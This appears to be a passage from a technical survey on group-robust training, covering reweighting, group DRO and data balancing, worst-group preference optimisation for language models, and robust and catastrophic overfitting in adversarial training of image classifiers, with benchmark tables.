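Classification losses only approach zero, so the weights might still affect the network as the loss falls. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on networks trained to tell cats from dogs. They weighted one class by up to 256 times as much as the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early on, the weighting changed how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end it made no visible difference, and networks with different weightings made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed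 only in their random starting points.

The form of the usual loss helps explain this. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a margin m, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. Weighting the example by 256 gives $256\,e^{-m} \approx e^{-(m-5.5)}$, which is the same as reducing the margin by 5.5. Long training keeps increasing the margins, so this fixed shift matters less and less. A linear model ends up separating the classes by the widest possible margin, and that solution depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) presents a formal theory of the effect.

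Byrd and Lipton found that a weight penalty, which stops the margins from growing, restored some of the weighting's influence. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They considered the penalty an awkward remedy because its strength then determines how much the weighting matters, and nobody knows how to choose that strength for this purpose.

Group DRO also changes the group weights during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to that case in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss, such as the one they trained with 784 weights on six images of digits. Every gradient step adds some multiple of each image to the model's weights, and reweighting changes only the multiples. Exactly one such combination fits all six labels, so every scheme that fits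 them perfectly ends at the same model. In the experiment, average-case training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all reached that model. They still did with a small penalty on the model's weights. A penalty 100 times larger led to three different models, but none of them could fit the data perfectly.

The proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks trained for a very long time. Group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds under standard settings suggests that the result holds only approximately for the networks people use. The result still explains why group DRO depends so heavily on regularisation.

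### Balancing the data

If long training washes out the weights, a developer can change the data instead. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two simple ways of doing this. One draws every group equally often. The other discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They also included CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of some identities correlate with toxicity. Worst-group accuracy came out as follows:

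| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the two balancing methods, discarding examples and equal sampling, differ from group DRO by no more than the noise. Discarding made each pass through the data about seven times faster than under group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, discarding lost 1.5 points on average, while group DRO lost 10.3 and equal sampling 12. Discarding examples can change which classifier has the widest margin, but reweighting them cannot.

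Average-case training reached 79.7% on CelebA here, against 47.8% in the best setting that Sagawa and colleagues found. The wider search over settings probably accounts for much of that difference, so a new method's reported advantage over a weakly tuned baseline may include gains that tuning alone would have produced.

The best evidence for group DRO comes from MultiNLI, where it beat the next-best method by 8.4 points. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that equal sampling did slightly worse than average-case training on this dataset. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the correlation between negation words and labels is too mild for balancing to be worthwhile. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a model must use other clues for most of the data. Balancing the groups by discarding data would drop about 96% of the pairs to remove a clue that rarely matters,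 while group DRO can raise the weight on the hard groups only as far as necessary.

Sagawa and colleagues also show theoretically that, for convex losses, some fixed weighting always has the group DRO solution among its minimisers. They constructed a non-convex example in which no fixed weighting does. Even when a suitable weighting exists, finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first.

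### Retraining only the last layer

The final layer of a classifier combines features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether average-case training fails to learn the right features or learns them but combines them badly. They trained networks on Waterbirds images and found that replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on grey ones. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

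Their method therefore leaves the earlier layers alone. After ordinary training, it discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group, which takes minutes. Its worst-group accuracy was close to the published figures for group DRO:

| Dataset | Average-case training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
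| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The two methods didn't learn from the same data, however. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer on the validation set, which other methods use only to choose settings. In Waterbirds, that set has about 1,200 images and half of its waterbirds are on land, so it probably contains more than a hundred waterbirds on land, the rarest group, compared with 56 in the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared the methods with equal numbers of minority examples, and group DRO generally corrected the models more. The study suggests this is likely because group DRO can adjust every layer and learns from the whole training set.

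The network must also have already learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy clue, above a photograph of a car or truck. A new last layer could recover the vehicle almost perfectly when the digit matched it in 99% of training images, but much of the information about the vehicle was missing when the digit matched in every image. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). The same caution applies to group DRO, because high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network ignores the spurious feature (*BiasFlow*, 2026).

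### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so somebody has to suspect the spurious feature in advance and pay for the labelling. Imperfect labels can still help. In CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with average-case training.

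*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tries to find the neglected examples automatically. It first trains a network briefly in the ordinary way and collects the training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. The idea is that a briefly trained network relies on the easy correlation, so its errors can be used to find the examples where that correlation fails. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up only about 1% of the data but 19% of the errors.

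Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between average-case training and group DRO. Its advantage over average-case training depends on how well that baseline was tuned. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1%, barely above the 73.5% for average-case training.

Just Train Twice still needs group labels for choosing settings such as the length of the first training run. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. But only 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9% on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues found that every method they tested lost 10 to 24 points when the validation set had no group labels. Labels therefore seem to matter more for choosing a model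 than for training it.

Later work supports this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models and found that choosing models by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses group labels only from the validation set to weight each training example, and matches or exceeds several methods that have group labels for the whole training set. However, the comparison table in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) adds little independent evidence about group DRO, equal sampling and Just Train Twice, because nearly all its figures for them are identical to those in the original papers.

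### When the weights swing

Estimates of a small group's loss are noisy. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains 1.5 images of waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of such batches contain none. Sampling the four groups equally raises the average to 32 per batch, but the training set has only 56 of these images, so each one appears about every two batches and is easy to memorise.

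Group DRO sets each group's weight using an exponential of its accumulated noisy loss estimates. If two groups are equally hard, the step size is 0.1 and the measured difference between their losses has random noise of size 1, noise alone would typically move the weights from 0.5 each to about 0.88 and 0.12 after 400 updates. In real training, the loss falls for the group with more weight and rises for the other, which pulls the weights back. This correction is delayed, so the weights can overshoot. *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes group DRO's weights as potentially highly variable and the resulting gradients as unstable.

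Liu and colleagues observed such swings in CVaR training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples oscillated between 1% and 10%. They then changed Just Train Twice to recompute its list of errors during the second training run. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

The groups' losses must also be comparable. In speech recognition, *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports that group DRO raised the character error rate of the worst language, Cantonese, from 66.9% to 105.4%. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors.) The average over all languages in the test rose from 19.5% to 38.8%. The paper's own method computes the losses on groups of matched length and smooths the maximisation, which made training more stable.

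Inferring groups during training adds another source of instability, because examples can move between groups. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group prompts by how often the model currently solves them. They smooth each group's loss with a moving average and reassign a prompt only when its success rate has crossed the boundary between groups by a set margin.

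### What the average loses

Group DRO usually lowers average accuracy by a few points. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, the changes were:

| Dataset | Worst group, average-case training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, average-case training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

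These averages weight each group by its share of the training data. On Waterbirds, 73% of the weight goes to landbirds on land, whose background helps the model classify them. If all four groups were equally common, the average-case model in Liu and colleagues' tests would score 85.4%, while group DRO would score at least 91.4%, its accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO therefore lowers average accuracy on a population like the training data, but raises it on one where bird type and background are no longer correlated.

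The trade-off can be much less favourable. In one artificial task in the 2026 reproducibility study, nearly all minority examples were misclassified at first. Group DRO corrected about half of them but lowered accuracy in the majority groups. Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They found that the algorithms improved robustness under only some kinds of shift between groups, and that raising worst-group accuracy could worsen other important measures.

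## Can preference training and reinforcement learning serve the worst-off group?

In small experiments, training a language model on the preferences of its worst-served group helps that group, with little visible harm to the others. But balancing the data achieves much of the same gain, and a method that uses only raw losses can pick the wrong group as worst off. Two groups of people may also want different answers to the same question, a difficulty that doesn't arise in classifying bird photographs.

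### One reward model for people who disagree

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the rewards of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when developers fit a single reward model to comparisons from several groups, the best fit reproduces the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

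Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who choose answer A over answer B nine times in ten, and 20% from people who choose it one time in ten. The pooled data favour A 74% of the time, so A's fitted reward is about 1.05 above B's. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal model's odds of giving A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{1.05/\beta}$, which is about 35,000 when β is 0.1. The minority would almost never get the answer it prefers.

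Chakraborty and colleagues measured the first half of this effect by having GPT-4 imitate two groups of annotators. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices, where guessing would score 50%:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

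More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already fits the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that no method can use anonymous comparisons to learn the model with the highest average reward across users. Developers need at least some information about who made which choice.

### Maximising the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF gives each group u its own reward model $r_u$ and solves

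$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which tells a society to maximise the utility of its worst-off member. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refit each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
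2. Compute every group's expected reward under the current language model and find the lowest.
3. Take a reinforcement-learning step that raises this reward, and return to step 2.

The developer must know which comparisons came from the same person and how many groups to look for, but not who belongs to which group. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds.

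In the smaller of two experiments, GPT-2 completed film reviews. The majority group made up 80% of the data and preferred positive reviews, while the minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so one review could satisfy both.

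The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. The win rates for the two groups in each pair, with the majority first, were:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10:1 data | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
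| Single reward, 1:1 data | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained on 1:1 data. Compared with that model, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points. Balancing the data alone closed between about half and four-fifths of the gap between the 10:1 model and MaxMin-RLHF. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so none of these gains is convincing on its own, although MaxMin-RLHF scored higher for all six groups.

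Training only on the current worst group resembles the hard selection rule that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in group DRO. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, lists training instability as a drawback of MaxMin-RLHF, along with the computation needed for several reward models and a reinforcement-learning run.

### Reweighting groups without a reward model

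Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected answer $y_l$, using the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average of this loss with its maximum over groups. At each step, their algorithm draws one comparison from the pooled data, computes its loss L, and updates the weight $\alpha_g$ of the group it came from:

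$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,L\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from that group. The only change from the group DRO update is the factor $N/N_g$, which also scales the gradient step. This factor corrects for how often each group is sampled. A group that supplies a tenth of the data is sampled a tenth of the time, so each of its comparisons is weighted ten times as much.

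Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers, whereas MaxMin-RLHF has to find one answer for everyone. Group robust preference optimisation therefore helps groups whose preferences the model learns badly, but it doesn't determine what the model should say when it can't tell which group the user belongs to.

Because the maximum may sacrifice too much average performance, they offer a mixed objective:

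$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

The developer fixes the weights $\mu_g$, and raising χ from 0 to 1 moves the objective from the average to the worst case. With five groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the total weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was a random other option. The experiment used a squared loss that targets a fixed margin between the two answers, because DPO can push the margin towards infinity. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and the five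 countries' losses ended closer together.

The weights rose for two groups that the model had predicted poorly before this stage. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the model's poor predictions there. Whom the training protects also depends on how groups are defined. Treating each country's most popular option as correct protects small countries from large ones, but it trains the model against minority opinion within each country.

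Ramesh and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold and halved the step size of the group weights whenever the worst-group loss stopped improving for 4,000 steps. In some simulations, the group-robust squared loss overfitted, achieving a lower worst-group validation loss than the ordinary version but leading to worse actions. They also found that group-robust training had little advantage when groups were equally large and equally hard.

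### When the worst-off group is only noisy

Like a single mislabelled example, a whole group can have a high loss because its choices are hard to predict, rather than because the model serves it badly. Suppose one group chooses between answers at random and another prefers the same kind of answer 95% of the time. Before training, h is zero and the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.69, for both groups. No model can get below 0.69 on new choices from the random group, while the consistent group's loss could fall to 0.20. The untrained model therefore already minimises the worst-group loss, and helping the consistent group does not improve the objective.

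The weights make this worse because, once the consistent group's loss falls to 0.20, the random group's weight grows faster than the consistent group's at every step. With a step size of 0.01, it would be more than a hundred times as large after another thousand steps. The model may then memorise the random choices, which lowers the training loss without helping anyone.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising regret, the loss above the best that any available model could reach on that group:

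$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big[L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')\big]$$

In the example above, the random group starts with a regret of 0 and the consistent group starts with 0.49, so training concentrates on the group it can help.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two groups of numbers. In one, every value is 0.1. In the other, values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both groups, and its loss is the squared error:

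| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, which saves the random group 0.03 and costs the constant group 0.21. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3.

Regret would also fix a problem with how MaxMin-RLHF compares groups. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged. But the addition can change which group has the lowest reward, and so which group MaxMin-RLHF trains on. Regret avoids this because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Chakraborty and colleagues use regret in their theory, measuring how far a model falls short of the best model for each group, but their training objective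 compares raw rewards.

Calculating regret requires the best reachable loss for each group, which is unknown and usually takes extra training runs to estimate. The method in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) avoids those runs and is nearly twice as fast as Agarwal and Zhang's. On the celebrity photographs, it beat group DRO when one group had noisier labels than another, but did slightly worse without the added noise. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) notes that the regret objective still has kinks where two groups tie for the highest regret, so the gradient still jumps there.

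Subtracting the best reachable loss can also hide a real disadvantage. If a model handles a language poorly and fine-tuning cannot fix that, regret is low for the language's speakers even though the model serves them badly. Agarwal and Zhang show that minimising regret can select the worse model. In their example, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second is plainly preferable, but minimising regret selects the first because a third model has zero loss on the first group, so all loss on that group counts as regret.

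*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, a method for language models that minimises the largest regret across subgroups. A sensible test of any worst-group method would be to add a group with random preferences and see whether results for the other groups get worse.

### Groups of prompts that move during training

Panaganti and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, grouping prompts into ten bins by how often the model solves them. They count an attempt as successful if at least one of eight sampled answers, called rollouts, is correct. Prompts change bins as the model improves. Their baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several rollouts for each prompt and scores each relative to the average of the set. One of their methods, Prompt-GDRO, gives more weight to bins with a high recent loss.

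Another, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many rollouts each bin gets instead of changing the weights, and keeps the average at four per prompt. More rollouts reduce the noise in a prompt's gradient. If one rollout from bin b has gradient variance $v_b$, total noise is lowest when the number of rollouts is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many. Panaganti and colleagues call this allocator a second adversary, although its purpose is to help the model learn.

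They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers to a test problem was correct:

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and they don't show whether the worst group benefited. In a smaller test on the MATH dataset, accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO, which smooths the losses over time, spread its weight over about 24.

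Prompts moved up through the bins at very different speeds for the three models. After 605 steps, the smallest model still had about 45% of the prompts in the bottom bin, where it almost never found a correct answer. The middle-sized model had more than half of the prompts in the bins between 50% and 80% by step 366. The largest model had nearly emptied the bottom bin by step 430 and had most prompts above 80%.

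Early in training, Prompt-GDRO put its extra weight on partly solved problems rather than the hardest ones. This probably helped, because when every rollout for a prompt is wrong, GRPO's relative scores are all zero, and extra weight on that prompt teaches the model nothing about solving it. Panaganti and colleagues also compute each bin's loss from these relative scores, so the loss is not simply the bin's failure rate. The gains are stronger evidence for a good curriculum than for strict worst-case training.

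The extra bookkeeping slows the stage that computes the relative scores. On the 4-billion-parameter model, that stage took 0.04 seconds per step under GRPO, 0.36 under Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 under Rollout-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues tested the two GDRO methods only separately.

### Robustness without group labels

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) protect against any preference distribution within a set distance of the training data, instead of using groups. One version measures distance by KL divergence, which in effect gives more weight to comparisons the model fits badly. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's examples must move to match the other's, so the adversary can alter the comparisons as well as reweight them.

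They say that training the adversary and the model in turn is unstable and impractical for large language models, and they replace the inner maximisation with approximations that ordinary gradient descent can handle. On Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, they report better results than DPO when the test rewarded different qualities from those favoured in the training data. A reward model supplied the training preferences, so the shift was between automated scores, not between groups of people.

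Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine protection against changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts and in the preferences themselves. The last part has a useful side effect. If an adversary may flip a preference with probability up to ρ, the worst expected loss for a pair with a positive margin m = βh is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho m$$

This is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.2 when ρ is 0.1. The margin therefore stops growing, whereas in long training runs of classifiers, growing margins erase the effect of group weights. Jian and Yang's guarantee for simplified models still depends on the smallest group. Its error bound shrinks with the fourth root of that group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group.

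None of these studies used large models. Xu and colleagues and Panaganti and colleagues used models of up to eight billion parameters, Chakraborty and colleagues went up to seven billion, and Ramesh and colleagues went up to two billion. Only Ramesh and colleagues trained on the opinions of real people from different groups, and those opinions were answers to multiple-choice questions.

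## Why does robustness fade or collapse during adversarial training?

Adversarial training can make an image classifier robust, but continuing the training can undo some or all of the gain. In robust overfitting, the network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new images. In catastrophic overfitting, it loses nearly all its resistance to strong attacks within an epoch (one pass through the training data), but still resists the weak attack used in training. Neither problem shows up in the training loss. Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers, with little direct evidence of either effect in language models.

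### One-step and many-step attacks

The two usual training attacks are the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many. The one-step perturbation is

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The many-step attack starts from a zero or random perturbation and repeats a smaller step of size α:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

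The clip operation keeps every pixel change within ε. On CIFAR-10, researchers commonly set ε to 8/255, or eight brightness levels, and take ten steps of 2/255. Each step requires another gradient, so ten-step training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, while one-step training takes about twice as much.

The one-step attack works well only if the loss keeps rising in a straight line as the perturbation grows. Suppose the loss rises until the perturbation reaches ε/2, then falls back to its starting value at ε. The one-step attack jumps to ε and finds no increase in loss, while an attack that takes small steps stops near the peak at ε/2. A network trained only on one-step attacks can therefore reach a low training loss by learning a loss curve of this shape, without becoming robust.

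### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran Mądry and colleagues' many-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on the test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut, then fell to 48.6%, even though it kept rising on the training images. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period.

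The same decline appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of nearly nine points over the last five epochs, but the drop is much larger than that.

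Early stopping avoids most of the loss of robustness. The developer sets some training images aside, measures robust accuracy on them after each epoch and keeps the best version of the network. With 1,000 images set aside, a smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best version chosen using the test set itself reached 53.3%.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a newer method that balances accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% under the same test by stopping the older method early. None of the other remedies they tried worked better on its own. Weight penalties left final robust accuracy at 47.0% or less, and two ways of altering the training images left it at about 51%. Robust accuracy peaked higher in larger networks but still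 declined afterwards, and smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak and made the decline smoother.

### Too little data, or the wrong features?

One proposed cause is that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In a toy model of how this can happen, each example has 10,000 features, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A simple classifier flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all its training examples and uses the result as its weights.

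Trained on a single example, this classifier gets more than 99.9% of new examples right. But if an attacker may shift every feature by 0.5, it gets almost all of them wrong. The noise in the 10,000 weights mostly cancels out on an ordinary example, but the attacker can choose the direction of each shift so that its effects add up. When the classifier is trained on ten examples, the weights are less noisy, and it gets more than 99% right under the same attack.

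Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, and the best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Late in training, however, robust accuracy fluctuated by more than four points and averaged only 52.9%. A shortage of data explains why a network can resist attacks on its training images and fail on new ones, but not why its robustness on new images declines instead of levelling off.

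A close fit to the training attacks also does not have to be harmful. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that some large networks have almost no robust training error and still do well on new data, provided that the data are clean and the classes well separated. The proof does not show that gradient descent will find such networks.

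Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, proposed a cause for the decline itself. Some features belong to more than one class, as wheels belong to both cars and trucks. For each class, they recorded how much every feature contributed to that class's score on attacked images. They then measured how similar these contributions were between classes and added up the positive similarities:

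| Stage of training | Shared-feature score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best version | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wei and colleagues argue that wheels help the network tell a car from a frog, but also raise its score for "truck". Early in training, the wheels help more than they hurt. Later, when the loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring the wheels and relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. In a simplified linear model, they proved that training drops features shared between classes altogether once ε passes a threshold, even though keeping them would improve robust accuracy.

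The account fits two other observations. With ε = 2/255, there is little robust overfitting and the shared-feature score hardly changes. The score also doesn't fall much when the network learns from another network's probabilities, which can label a car as partly a truck and so penalise the network less for using wheels, a feature both classes share. But the score can't be the whole explanation, because at epoch 10 it was higher than at the end of training, while robust accuracy was lower. The study also didn't change the shared features alone to test whether robustness would change too.

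### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues had seen one-step training produce networks with no resistance to many-step attacks, and researchers long dismissed the method as ineffective. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it could work if the attack started from a random perturbation. They also gave the failure its name. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step attack:

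| Training attack | Unaltered images | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of ε, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 1.25ε, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 2ε, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

The two collapsed networks did well on unaltered images, so a developer would not have noticed the collapse from ordinary accuracy. Wong and colleagues could detect it by running a five-step attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch. Stopping training when they detected the collapse left the networks with robust accuracies of 38.9% and 40.4%.

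Testing a stronger attack on the training images distinguishes the two kinds of overfitting, because it reveals catastrophic overfitting, while robust overfitting doesn't show on those images at all. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues used a smaller step to avoid catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

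A random start may help because, without one, the attack moves each pixel by the full ε or not at all. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network then becomes robust only to perturbations of exactly those sizes. Many-step attacks on collapsed networks did tend to find perturbations between zero and ε. A step of 2ε always moves a pixel to the ε limit, wherever it started, which would explain why the collapse returned at that step size.

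Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They modified ten-step training to test whether varied perturbations mattered, and robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the standard version. They argued instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the straight-line approximation behind the one-step attack is more accurate over a shorter distance.

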